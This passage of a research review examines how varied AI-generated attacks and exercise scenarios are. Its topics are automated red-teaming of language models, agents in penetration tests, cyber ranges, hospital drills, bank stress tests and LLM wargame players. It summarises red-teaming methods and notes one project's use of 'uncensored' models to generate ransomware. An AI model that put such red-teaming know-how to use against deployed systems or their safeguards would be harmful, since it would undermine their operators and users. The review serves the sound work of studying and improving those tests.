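Song and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list can't include new strategies. An attack that fits no label earns no coarse reward, though it can still earn the fine one. At most 1.17% of attacks in the main run had no label. This could mean that the list was nearly complete or that the labelling model put unfamiliar attacks under the nearest heading. The separate list of 397 has the same limitation, so a new strategy might not be counted in either training or evaluation. A developer could remove a known strategy from the training list and see whether the attacker still finds it.

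A grid like Rainbow Teaming's has the same problem, because the search can't add to the ten attack styles it is given. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups attacks by how similar their texts are. This can produce groups nobody named in advance, but the groups depend on how similarity is measured. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a method of this type with RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus spread its attacks more widely by embedding distance, while the grouping method found more localised clusters of behaviour, so which one was more varied depends on the measure.

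A further risk is that a model used to judge novelty or success may miss the same things as the attacker. In the NVIDIA experiments, models from the Qwen family wrote the examples, the disguises, the marking criteria and the attacks, and in some runs they also played the defender and the judge. If Qwen models rarely generate examples of some kind of misuse, that kind is unlikely to appear at any stage of the process. For some unfamiliar goals, every attack failed because the model that wrote the briefs had changed the details of the goal. Separate, mostly rule-based scoring programs exposed the mismatch. None of these experiments measures how often attackers and judges miss the same things, so the size of the risk is unknown.

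People also set limits when they write the attacker's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found that the instructions asked for very different things. They then ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacker and method, changing only the instructions and the defender. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer.

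Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured success and not the range of failures found. But the reasoning is sound when the attacker is given a named harm, since an attacker told to look for physical harm may find many routes to it and never test for a privacy leak.

### Whether people find different failures

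If attackers and judges do share blind spots, human red teams might catch what they miss. The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks provides little evidence on this. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles, each of which asked the user to break an AI system in a particular way. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Those working by hand were several times faster when they succeeded.

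This mostly compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. Just over half of the "automated" cases also included work by hand, and people who can write a script may already be more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also note that users have more reason to automate hard puzzles than easy ones. Since each puzzle had a fixed goal, the solve rates don't show whether the two groups would have found different weaknesses if they had chosen their own goals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that averages for people in open competitions mix experts with beginners, and that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person.

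In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines for security holes of any kind. The professionals made 69 valid reports, which covered 49 different holes. Most of the professionals found the same two holes, but most of the other holes were found by only one or two people each. The most productive testers found 13 each, about a quarter of the total.

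The best agent, a version of the team's own system ARTEMIS, made nine valid reports and ranked second overall. Agents were good at working through the network systematically, but they raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Several simpler agents reported mainly what a standard scanner would find. All the agents ran on models from 2025, so some of these gaps may have closed.

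The differences among the professionals' findings are more relevant to variety than the ranking. Hiring a second professional would usually have added several new vulnerabilities to the list. Lin and colleagues ran only two versions of ARTEMIS, so their data can't show whether ten copies of one agent would differ in their findings as much as the professionals did.

Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Their own searches also had gaps, because few of them used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for.

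*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team divides work between software and people. The software generates and scores attacks in bulk, which lets the team cover more risks than it could by hand. People choose which risks matter, define new kinds of harm and judge replies that call for medical knowledge or familiarity with another culture. The paper is an account of the team's experience and doesn't count what people and software each found.

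Its case studies include failures that the attackers described above would probably miss. In one, the team examined how a chatbot replies to people in distress who aren't trying to break it. An attacker trained to get past refusals isn't rewarded for writing messages like theirs. In another, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing application, outside the AI model. More varied chatbot messages would not have exposed it. An agent that could inspect the whole application might have found the component, but only if somebody had included it in the test.

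## Cyber exercises written by models

Expert red teamers spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day cyber defence exercise. An attack path is the chain of steps that takes an intruder from outside a network to a goal inside it, and every step has to work on the machines the defenders will use. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the 30 person-month figure in *AEGIS* to explain why their team at the Singapore Armed Forces built software to do much of this preparation.

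Scenarios are expensive to produce, so sets of them stay small. In *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution*, Garg, Boualouache and colleagues reviewed 107 publications on exercises held on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that people can attack and defend safely. They found that many exercises are still static and labour-intensive and make limited use of current information about threats. As with tabletop exercises, a language model could be an improvement even if its scenarios were rather repetitive.

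### Chat models for tabletops

A planner can write a tabletop exercise with an ordinary chat model because the exercise needs no working attack. Hays and White suggested this in 2024, when official US guidance advised at least three months of planning for a tabletop. In the weekly exercises they propose, engineers practise on the systems they look after, so much of the variety across a company comes from differences between those systems. Within one engineer's weekly series, the variety depends on the model, because the exercises are meant to keep confronting the team with new attack strategies.

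Hays and White also propose a preparedness score, which adds up ratings for skill, knowledge, resources, team cohesion, adaptability and experience. None of these ratings measures how many kinds of incident a team has rehearsed, so a team that has practised one phishing attack fifty times could score as well as one that has practised fifty different attacks.

The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) offers guidance to US state and local governments, many of which have little money or staff for exercises. According to its published summary, generative AI can make scenarios faster to produce, more scalable and highly customisable, but users must supply detailed data and prompts. The summary uses "variety" only to describe the range of cyber and physical exercises a government could design. The Center's podcast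 episode on the same guidance, *The Use of GenAI to Refine Your TTX Development*, lists customisation, cost, risks and the role of people among its highlights, but not repetition across scenarios.

Customisation makes a county water utility's scenarios different from a school district's, but it does not ensure variety within each set. All ten of the utility's scenarios could still be about ransomware.

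Some practitioners see variation mainly as a defect. Cisco's incident response team used models to write the report that follows a tabletop exercise, and complained of "inconsistencies" between runs. A model might recommend that everyone in the organisation reset their password in one run, and only some people in the next. The team reduced the problem with narrow prompts, fixed sources and rigid templates. This makes sense for a report, which describes a single exercise that has already happened. A planner who used the same template to write scenarios would probably lose useful variety along with the mistakes.

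### Repeated runs of the same incident

ASCERT, a Norwegian research project that ran from 2021 to 2025, produced a prototype that writes interactive cyber exercises. The user chooses a response, and the program supplies the consequences. In *Evaluating ASCERT*, Palumickas, Yamin and colleagues (2026) gave the prototype source material on three real incidents (the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, Equifax and SolarWinds) to see how well it could reproduce them. They also ran it several times with the same inputs. The scenarios were varied and suited their context, but repeated runs did not reliably give the same results. The team considers this a weakness to fix, but also says the variability reflects how unpredictable real attacks are.

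That comparison favors the program. Real attacks differ because attackers have different aims and tools and react to defenders, whereas repeated runs of a language model differ at least partly because the software picks words at random. The two could vary by similar amounts even if the model never produced the kinds of difference that matter to a defender.

Variation between runs also isn't coverage of different threats. The entropy of a generator's output splits into two parts,

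$$H_{\text{total}} = H_{\text{threat}} + H_{\text{detail}},$$

where $H_{\text{detail}}$ is the average entropy among scenarios about the same threat. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the effective number of scenarios is the effective number of threats times the effective number of versions of each. Suppose one generator writes only about ransomware, in eight equally common versions, and another writes about four threats in two versions each. Both have eight effective scenarios, and with either one, two runs will differ seven times out of eight. A repeatability test would give them the same result, although one covers four times as many threats.

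When the input names the incident, as in the ASCERT test, $H_{\text{threat}}$ should be close to zero. Ten different versions of the Colonial Pipeline attack may give staff useful practice, but they would be practicing for an attack on a pipeline company every time.

Trainers have good reason to want repeatable scenarios. If two teams face different scenarios, the team with the higher score may only have faced an easier attack. The same problem arises when one team takes an exercise before and after a training course. The Norwegian Computing Center's *AI-based scenario management for cyber range training (ASCERT)* notes that there are few reliable ways to measure what participants learn over time, and scenarios that change unpredictably make this harder. But a team that sees the same scenario twice may simply remember the answer, so a training programme needs fixed scenarios for comparisons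 and different ones for its other exercises.

For a written tabletop exercise, a planner can save the text and give every team the same scenario. An interactive exercise is harder to repeat because the model writes the consequences during play, so two teams that make the same decision may get different results. A planner could fix in advance what the attacker has done and what each log contains, and leave only the wording to the model.

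### One model in five roles

Asking a model to play different attackers is an obvious way to get different attacks. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five hacking groups that analysts link to Russia, China and North Korea. Its instructions for each role described that group's documented aims and methods. The model attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a company and one on a pair of critical organisations, while another AI agent defended them.

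All 20 runs opened with the same basic techniques for exploring the network and guessing passwords. The groups' distinctive methods appeared only later, mostly on the company network, where the attackers got further. In eight of the ten runs on that network, the attacker took over the same piece of the defender's security software, a step none of the five profiles had suggested. The attacks converged even though this model, unlike the red-team attackers Tava trained, had not been trained to win at one kind of attack.

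Some of the similarity probably has little to do with the model. All the attackers had the same tools and faced the same two networks, and most human testers would probably start by exploring too. Balassone and colleagues used only one attacker model and had no human attackers for comparison. The instructions also had some effect, since 55% to 80% of the techniques used on the company network appear in the official profile of the group being imitated. However, the profiles overlap, which weakens this as evidence that the attacks were distinct.

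A strong defence reduces variety further. The layout of the network of critical organisations stopped nearly every attack early, so the defenders saw little beyond the opening that the attacks shared. A well-protected company that ordered exercises with five different adversaries could run almost the same exercise five times. It could avoid this by starting some exercises with the attacker already inside the network.

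Tung and colleagues also saw narrow searching when they tried two existing AI agents on the 46-machine CIDeX network. One agent kept working on minor information leaks at a web server and ignored more promising machines. The other got in but then searched only one part of the internal network. Tung and colleagues write that skilled testers usually look around more widely before committing to an approach, but this is their professional judgement, as no human tester attempted the same task under the same conditions. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models may search more widely.

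AEGIS avoids the problem by scanning every machine rather than letting the language model decide where to look. It searches for published flaws in the software it finds and tests each attack separately. It then looks for a chain of working attacks that reaches a goal the operators set. The language model also suggests up to five configuration mistakes for each machine and, for machines that seem to belong to office staff, up to five ways to trick the user.

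Preparation took days rather than months. Participants rated the resulting attack paths comparably to human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge, but these ratings don't measure variety. AEGIS keeps only attacks that give the intruder control of a machine, the ability to run code or a set of stolen passwords, so its paths can't include a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline.

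### Variety from a catalogue

A simple way to stop a model from favouring certain threats is to let something else choose the threat. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns a cybersecurity card game into a browser game in which language models play the user's teammates. The software draws four attack cards at random, one for each phase of an intrusion, so the models can't steer every game towards phishing. With ten cards per phase (an invented figure), the deck would give 10,000 possible attacks, but they would all come from the same forty cards, and a threat without a card would never occur.

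*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios without a language model. The paper lists variety among seven properties a scenario generator should have. A planner states which subsystems a network must contain and how they may connect, and a logic solver finds the networks that obey these rules. The program then adds a storyline by placing "locks", which block off parts of the network, and "keys", such as stolen login details, that open them. It always puts a key where the attacker can reach it before the lock, so every scenario has a solution.

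The number of possible networks grows quickly with the number of subsystems. The last column here is the number of networks divided by the number of layouts:

| Subsystems | Layouts | Networks | Networks per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 15,552 | 576 |
| 8 | 499 | 287,424 | 576 |
| 10 | 3,392 | 1,953,792 | 576 |
| 12 | 19,974 | 11,505,024 | 576 |

The number of networks per layout stays the same, so the growth from about 16,000 networks to 11.5 million comes entirely from new ways of connecting the parts. The parts come from three types of subsystem with six vulnerabilities each, so all 11.5 million networks draw on at most 18 vulnerabilities, excluding flaws in the routers. Someone who trained on thousands of these networks might become very good at navigating unfamiliar ones but would keep meeting the same few vulnerabilities.

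Skandylas and Asplund checked for variety, which most developers of exercise generators don't seem to do. They compared the structure of 100 generated networks in a scatterplot and their software and vulnerabilities in a heatmap, and judged both to be highly varied. But a scatterplot's axes are scaled to fit the data, so even fairly similar networks can look well spread out. A comparison with 100 networks designed by people would have been more informative.

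In *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), a language model turns a planner's request into a proposed network and exercise. Ordinary software then matches each part of the proposal to something it can run from a catalogue, and rejects any part that has no match. The catalogue contains 294 ready-made copies of vulnerable software and 85 generators, which produce things such as chat logs, login details and backup files for players to find. Acosta and colleagues built 226 scenarios this way, with 867 separate challenges, and every scenario worked when they deployed it.

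The catalogue widens the set. The 226 scenarios used all 294 pieces of vulnerable software and all 85 generators, whereas a model choosing from memory might keep returning to a few famous flaws. The catalogue also makes scenarios easier to repeat. ScenarioForge saves each finished scenario with its random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, so a trainer can replay the scenario exactly or change the seed to get another.

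But the scenarios completely cover only the catalogue, so they have the same weakness as scenarios that cover a risk register. The vulnerable software is mostly for websites, data storage and networks. Threats that don't exploit a software flaw fit poorly in such a catalogue, however many scenarios it produces. Examples are a dishonest employee who copies files they are allowed to read and a caller who talks the help desk into resetting a password. The scenarios are also less independent than one would expect from their number, because the program expanded them from 30 specifications in five broad families.

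A planner can read through a catalogue, notice that it contains nothing about insiders, and add an entry or run a separate tabletop exercise. Planners can't inspect a language model's probabilities in the same way. Acosta and colleagues let users add their own entries and provide an AI tool to help write them. That tool also helped produce the 85 generators, so a language model's tendencies may have shaped part of the catalogue before anyone requested a scenario.

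### Whether hallucination produces new threats

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Mudassar Yamin, Hashmi and colleagues argue in *Applications of LLMs for Generating Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios* (2024), a paper from the ASCERT project, that this can be an advantage in exercises, because a scenario is fiction anyway and a model that isn't tied to past incidents may come up with an attack that nobody has prepared for. They say their method can simulate both known and novel threats.

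This is partly right, since an archive of past incidents can't contain the first attack of a new kind. But a false detail doesn't necessarily make a scenario different from the others in its set. A model could invent the same non-existent flaw in the same backup product every time, making the scenarios both wrong and repetitive. The method also includes retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to work from. Retrieval generally makes output more accurate, so it may reduce the inventions that are supposed to provide the novelty.

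Mudassar Yamin and colleagues had GPT models and experts review the scenarios for realism and applicability. These reviews didn't measure novelty, and a reviewer looking for realism might mark down a scenario for being unlike anything that has happened before. A better test would generate one set of scenarios with retrieval and another without, have experts remove the impossible ones, and count the different threats left in each set.

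On a cyber range, many of a model's mistakes produce scenarios that don't run. Acosta and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to write network definitions for 50 requests without their catalogue or checks. When it was given little more than the required file format, only four definitions worked, while 35 loaded as empty networks and the range software rejected ten. Detailed instructions and examples raised the number that worked to 41. With ScenarioForge, GPT-5.6 and a much smaller model both reached 50. Most of the failures were probably formatting mistakes rather than imaginative ideas about threats, so they don't refute the argument for hallucination. But they show that a designer needs a way to tell useful inventions from ordinary errors.

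In a tabletop exercise, an invented flaw can still be useful because nobody has to build it. Staff can discuss what they would do if their backup software were compromised, whether or not the flaw exists. But they may also come away believing something false, for example that their system would send an alert when it wouldn't. A planner can avoid this by asking the model for an imaginary flaw and telling the players that it is imaginary, which gives the same benefit without relying on the model to make a mistake.

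### Threats a model might leave out

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests and may also remove dangerous material from the training data. Either practice could eliminate a whole class of threat from a scenario set. An open refusal does limited harm, because the planner knows what is missing and can write that scenario without the model. A silent omission is worse because the planner gets no warning. For example, a model asked for ten attacks on a water company might leave out chemical tampering and write ten scenarios about stolen customer records instead.

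None of the studies of cyber exercises described here set out to measure whether models narrow the exercises. The attackers in *Synthetic APTs* didn't use several methods that real groups use. Apart from one phishing attempt, they didn't try to trick staff into letting them in, and they didn't write their own malware or cover their tracks. But Balassone and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to refusals, and there are simpler explanations. A practice network has no real staff to trick, and an attacker who can get in with a default password has little reason to write malware.

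The ASCERT project's publications include a paper on combining "censored" and "uncensored" models to generate ransomware, which suggests that the researchers found ordinary models too restrictive for that purpose. This is weak evidence about scenario writing, because writing ransomware is a very different task from writing a story about it. Refusals are likely to matter more on a cyber range, where the attack has to work, than in a tabletop exercise, which only needs a believable account of what happened.

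A planner could look for omissions by asking the model for a large number of scenarios without naming any threats, and then asking for a scenario about each threat on the risk register by name. If a threat never appears in the first set but the model writes a good scenario when asked for it, naming the threat is enough to fix the omission. If the model refuses, or writes something noticeably vaguer than its other scenarios, safety training or missing knowledge may be the cause. Running the same requests on a version of the model without safety training would help distinguish between these causes.

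## Hospital drills and financial stress scenarios

Reviewers usually read scenarios one at a time, so they can miss what the whole set lacks. In a study of hospital drills, two raters scored ten generated scenarios individually, but nobody scored them as a set. In a study of financial stress scenarios, the stories looked varied, and only statistical checks showed how similar their numbers were.

### Ten scenarios, scored one by one

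In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty...*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) built a tool on GPT-4 to write exercises for hospital trauma teams. They gave it US data on injuries, fires, boating accidents and transport accidents. The tool wrote ten scenarios with 62 patients in total. Each scenario took under a minute to write and cost about four cents.

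Two raters certified in trauma care scored every scenario out of 100 on a standard form covering learning objectives, staff tasks, changes in patients' conditions, debriefing and required resources. The generated scenarios had a median score of 78.5, compared with 94 for two published scenarios. The raters then suggested changes, typically after about 25 minutes with each scenario, and the revised versions also had a median of 94.

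Navarro and colleagues report "non-inferiority", meaning that a model and a human together do no worse than traditional authors. A comparison with two published scenarios is too weak to support that claim, and elsewhere they call the study preliminary. The raters' own comments also guided the revisions, so some of the gain may come from giving the raters what they had asked for. Still, a hospital might accept a slightly worse scenario if it costs four cents and takes half an hour of an expert's time.

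The revisions improved individual scenarios without making the set more varied. In one scenario, six people arrive with gunshot wounds after a shooting at a shopping centre. The revised version adds a massive transfusion protocol, a tourniquet check and a direct route to surgery for unstable patients with bleeding in the chest. These corrections are useful, but the shooting and the six patients are the same. The median of 94 does not measure variety, since ten versions of this scenario set in different shopping centres could have produced the same figure.

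A review of the whole set might also have raised the question of size, since the scenarios average about six patients each. The Italian hospital that rehearsed a gas station explosion had 61 casualties in that exercise alone, almost as many as the ten generated scenarios combined. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their form doesn't assess triage accuracy, resource use or a hospital's capacity to absorb a surge of patients. They add that there is no widely accepted checklist for the content of mass-casualty scenarios.

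### What injury records leave out

The team told the tool to concentrate on the most common kinds of mass-casualty incident in the US. The paper's main text names three of the resulting types: a major vehicle collision, a building fire and a mass shooting. All three are sudden events that send injured people to hospital, as one would expect from the data. Such data contain little about pandemics, oxygen shortages or failures of electronic patient records, so a hospital that based its whole programme on them would probably never rehearse any of those. The tool was meant for trauma teams, so this matters only if a hospital also relies on it for all its other exercises.

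A good argument for using frequencies is that scenarios from expert planners may not match the incidents that really happen, as Navarro and colleagues point out. But risk also depends on severity. Suppose a chlorine leak is one fiftieth as common as a serious bus crash but injures a hundred times as many people. Chlorine leaks would then cause twice as many injuries overall, yet a tool that favours the most frequent incidents would leave them out. Even a tool that sampled incidents in proportion to their frequency would usually omit the rare ones from a set of ten.

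National figures can also hide local hazards. *Triaging in Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a June 2022 drill about a boat accident. The planners chose this scenario because many of the lakes near their training centre are flooded opencast coal mines. The scenario left open whether patients had injuries, hypothermia or intoxication, and some of the victims reached the emergency department without an ambulance. The US data also included boating accidents, but a model selecting the most common incidents nationwide would probably not choose one.

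Other tools leave the choice of hazard to the planner. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *SimBuilderGPT Getting Started Packet*, a guide to a custom chatbot for disaster drills, gives planners a sentence to fill in with the learners, the event, the setting, the patient and the actions to practise. It also has a table of ten categories, including infectious disease, hazardous chemicals and failures of power or oxygen. Working through the table would lead a hospital to rehearse several emergencies that injury records barely cover, but every hospital that did so would rehearse the same ten categories.

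### From a story to a loss

Financial firms' preparedness exercises include stress tests, in which a bank imagines an economic downturn and calculates how much it would lose. Masoud Soleimani of the University of Pisa used language models to write the downturn scenarios for *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios*, the paper on banks mentioned earlier. The paper's first version, from December 2025, described the results as coherent and specific to each country. A revised version from October 2026, with a newer model and many more checks, is much more sceptical. The figures below come from the revised version.

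The program assembles a profile of one of the G7 countries from official forecasts, sometimes adding recent headlines and profiles of similar countries. It then adds one of 30 prompts that Soleimani wrote, each about a different kind of trouble, such as a credit crisis, a cyberattack or a trade dispute. The model, GPT-5.6-luna in the main run, returns a short story and three numbers: economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate in late 2027. A filter rejects contradictory or extreme numbers. Ordinary software then simulates three months of returns on a portfolio of shares, bonds and gold, or on one of shares alone, and estimates the loss that only the worst 5% of outcomes would exceed.

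Combining seven countries, 30 prompts and four settings for the extra information produced 840 scenarios, and the filter accepted 838 of them. The estimated loss averaged about four times the normal level, but that multiple depends on constants Soleimani chose by hand, so the comparisons between scenarios are more informative.

### The prompt decides how bad things get

Each prompt suggested a range for how far growth should fall short of the forecast. The prompts came in three levels of severity, called contained, severe and systemic, and the model stayed close to the middle of every range:

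| Severity | Average shortfall in growth (points) | Standard deviation | Width of the suggested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 1.98 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Severe | 3.99 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Systemic | 6.32 | 0.58 | 5 |

The model did this even though the prompts told it not to default to the middle. The choice of prompt explained 87% of the variation in losses that remained after accounting for the country and other settings. Soleimani rightly attributes most of this to the design, since a model that is given a range and returns a number inside it is only following instructions. But the prompts gave no range for inflation, and the choice of prompt still explained 92% of the corresponding variation in inflation.

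The country made much less difference. The average shortfall ranged from 3.5 points for Italy to 4.1 for the United States, and most of that gap comes from differences in the official forecasts. A bank that asked for an Italian crisis and a Canadian one would get scenarios with different institutions and industries but a slump of about the same size.

Soleimani also ran the model without the suggested ranges, which provides the best available evidence on its output without that guidance. The average shortfall fell from 3.85 points to 2.20, and the standard deviation from 1.48 to 0.63. The model labelled 95% of the scenarios "severe" and none "contained", although the average shortfall was close to what the original prompts had treated as contained. A risk committee that asked for "severe" scenarios and read only the labels would not know that it had received similar, fairly mild recessions.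 This was one run of one model, and nobody has checked which set is more realistic. The milder recessions may well be more likely, but a stress test also needs some unlikely scenarios.

Most of the variety in the full set therefore came from the person who wrote the prompts. The ten scenarios with the largest losses all came from one prompt about a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets. If Soleimani had omitted that prompt, the set would have lacked all ten, and readers could not have told from the remaining scenarios that any were missing.

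### Stories that differ more than their numbers

Soleimani tested whether more alarming stories came with worse numbers, using a separate program to rate how severe each story sounded from its text alone. The correlation between that rating and the change in growth was −0.12. Growth tended to be slightly lower when the story sounded worse, as expected, but the rating accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in growth.

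Part of the weakness may come from the rating program, which nobody has compared with expert judgement. The one exception was the contained scenarios, where the link looked strong after a statistical correction for their narrow range of growth figures, though it was weaker when Soleimani repeated the run. Among the severe and systemic scenarios, which make up nearly three quarters of the total, there is no clear link in the data.

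This is a practical problem because committees debate a scenario's story, but the losses depend on its numbers. A committee could reject one scenario as too mild and approve another as frightening enough when both contain the same recession. It could also read thirty stories about banks, ports and power stations and conclude that the set was varied. Someone has to plot the numbers to see whether the scenarios actually differ.

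### Two banks with the same prompts

Soleimani's repeat run also gives a rough idea of what would happen if two banks used the same prompts and model. The average loss was 4.058 times the normal level in one run and 4.064 times in the other, and the same ten industries appeared most often in the stories as being at risk. But 43% of the scenarios had different titles and 46% had different growth figures, so anyone who compared individual scenarios would probably conclude that the banks had worked separately.

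A third run used Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from a different company. With the same prompts, its average shortfall in growth was 3.84 points, against 3.85 for GPT-5.6-luna. Its scenarios were much more spread out around that average, so a second model did add variety, but some of the spread was error. In about nine out of ten of its scenarios, the stated change in at least one of the three numbers was inconsistent with the reported level by more than half a point.

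Soleimani warns that if many institutions use models with similar prompts, their scenarios may become far more alike than the varied stories suggest. As safeguards, Soleimani suggests different prompts, different models and adjustments by experts. Given the results, different prompts seem the most important.

Some of the similarity between banks' scenarios is deliberate. Regulators such as the US Federal Reserve give banks common scenarios to compare losses across banks. Banks also write their own scenarios, which would ideally cover risks the regulator didn't think of. If every bank wrote these by giving language models similar prompts, the scenarios would add little to the common test.

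### The arithmetic of a shared gap

Suppose ten organisations each have a 30% chance of leaving a certain hazard out of their scenarios. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten leave it out is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one list, they all miss the hazard whenever the list does, which is 3 times in 10. In general, if the ten organisations use $k$ independent lists between them, the chance is

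$$P(\text{all miss}) = 0.3^k.$$

| Independent lists among the ten organisations | Chance that all ten miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

In every row, an average of three organisations miss the hazard. Sharing a list doesn't make a typical organisation less prepared, but it makes organisations miss the same hazards. With 100 such hazards, ten organisations sharing one list would all miss the same 30 or so, while ten with independent lists would almost certainly have no hazard that they all missed.

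In the second row of the table, even one independent alternative cuts the risk from 30% to 9%. But lists from two different companies' models may not be independent if the models tend to give similar answers.

The figure of 6 in a million is also far too low for human planners, because it holds only if every hazard is equally easy to overlook. If half the hazards are obvious and each organisation has a 5% chance of missing any one of them, while the other half are obscure and the chance is 55%, the average is still 30%. But the chance that ten independent organisations all miss a randomly chosen hazard rises to about 1 in 800, more than 200 times as high. Planners who read the same news and official guidance would have even more blind spots in common. Language models should therefore be compared with planners who share some blind spots, not with fully independent ones.

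A shared list might also be better than the ones it replaces. If it missed only 10% of hazards, the average number of organisations unprepared for a given hazard would fall from three to one, although the chance that all ten were unprepared would be 1 in 10. Whether the lower average matters more than that risk depends on how much the organisations can help each other. A hospital that has never rehearsed a chemical leak can send patients to a neighbour that has, unless the neighbour used the same list. If each hospital had to cope alone, the shared list would clearly be better. A shared list is also easier to correct, since one new entry reaches everybody, but people are less likely to notice what is missing when they have no other lists to compare it with.

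All of this assumes that leaving a hazard out of the scenarios leaves an organisation unprepared for it. That isn't always true, because a drill for another hazard may test the same functions.

### Whether organisations are converging

Nobody seems to have observed this kind of convergence among real banks or hospitals. Soleimani presents it as a possibility, and the two matching runs came from one researcher's computer. Rochester's packet shows how hospitals could come to share prompts, but it has no figures on how many use them. One of its sample prompts is about a shooting in a shopping mall, much like the scenario that Navarro and colleagues revised. That similarity may be due more to the news in the United States than to language models.

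Researchers could look for convergence by collecting exercise plans from a group of hospitals before and after they started using a model, labelling each plan by hazard, and measuring how much the hospitals' lists of hazards overlap. They would need to do the same for hospitals that hadn't adopted a model, because most hospitals add the same scenario after a pandemic or a large ransomware attack, whether or not they use one. Without that comparison group, researchers would wrongly attribute the added overlap to the model.

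## Crisis games with models as players

In a crisis game, or wargame, players make decisions for the sides in a conflict, and what each team practises depends on its opponent's moves. If a language model supplies those moves, the exercise can narrow during play, even when the scenario is well chosen. For example, a team could spend days practising against an adversary that never bluffs, panics or backs down.

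### How closely simulated teams match experts

The most direct comparison with experts used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same US-China game with these models and with people. This report uses the version in the 2024 AIES conference proceedings, which covers 107 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds. Working in 21 teams, they advised a US president on a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new automated weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, ranging from economic incentives to an invasion.

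In the simulated games, one model wrote a six-person team's whole discussion and then its decisions. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 13 of the 21 actions. For GPT-4, this was true of eight actions. These results are weaker evidence of agreement than they may seem, because 21 expert teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. By a rough calculation, if half the expert teams chose an action, the share among 80 simulated teams would have to differ by about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant.

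Simulated teams could also match all of these frequencies and still be less varied. Suppose there are four possible actions, and half the teams choose each one. If teams choose each action independently, all 16 combinations are equally common, but if every team follows one of two fixed plans, only two combinations occur.

The discussions differed more clearly. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", though GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's. Assigned personalities made no significant difference. Teams made up entirely of strict pacifists chose much the same actions as teams made up entirely of aggressive sociopaths. A planner who changed the players' personalities to vary the exercise would therefore have got nearly the same game.

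Newer models may do better, and so might using a separate model for each player, which this study didn't try. But research on simpler games also gives reason not to judge a simulation by its averages. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of models can reproduce how cooperation develops in human groups even when the individual models don't behave like individual people. According to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), more capable models also tend to be more deterministic.

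### Changing answers within a narrow range

Other evidence suggests that models are erratic. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the same game and let five older models answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and averaged the difference between every pair, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 and changing a text's meaning scored 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning. All five models exceeded that level, and the OpenAI models tested at a temperature of 0.2 still did.

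One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, stronger defences for the fleet, repairs to a damaged destroyer and no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for faster delivery of automated defences, and permission to use flares and sound cannons against militia boats. An officer carrying out these orders would find them very different, but the other side would see the same strategy, since both plans involve going to the UN, strengthening the fleet and trying to avoid a fight, and neither includes a concession or an attack.

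A player can therefore be inconsistent and still have a narrow range. For example, a model might choose sanctions, a naval patrol and a cyber operation a third of the time each. Human players might choose sanctions 70% of the time, and a patrol, a cyber operation, a concession, a withdrawal or a surprise attack 6% of the time each.

| | Model player | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two games differ | 67% | 49% |
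| Effective number of types | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Courses of action that can occur | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

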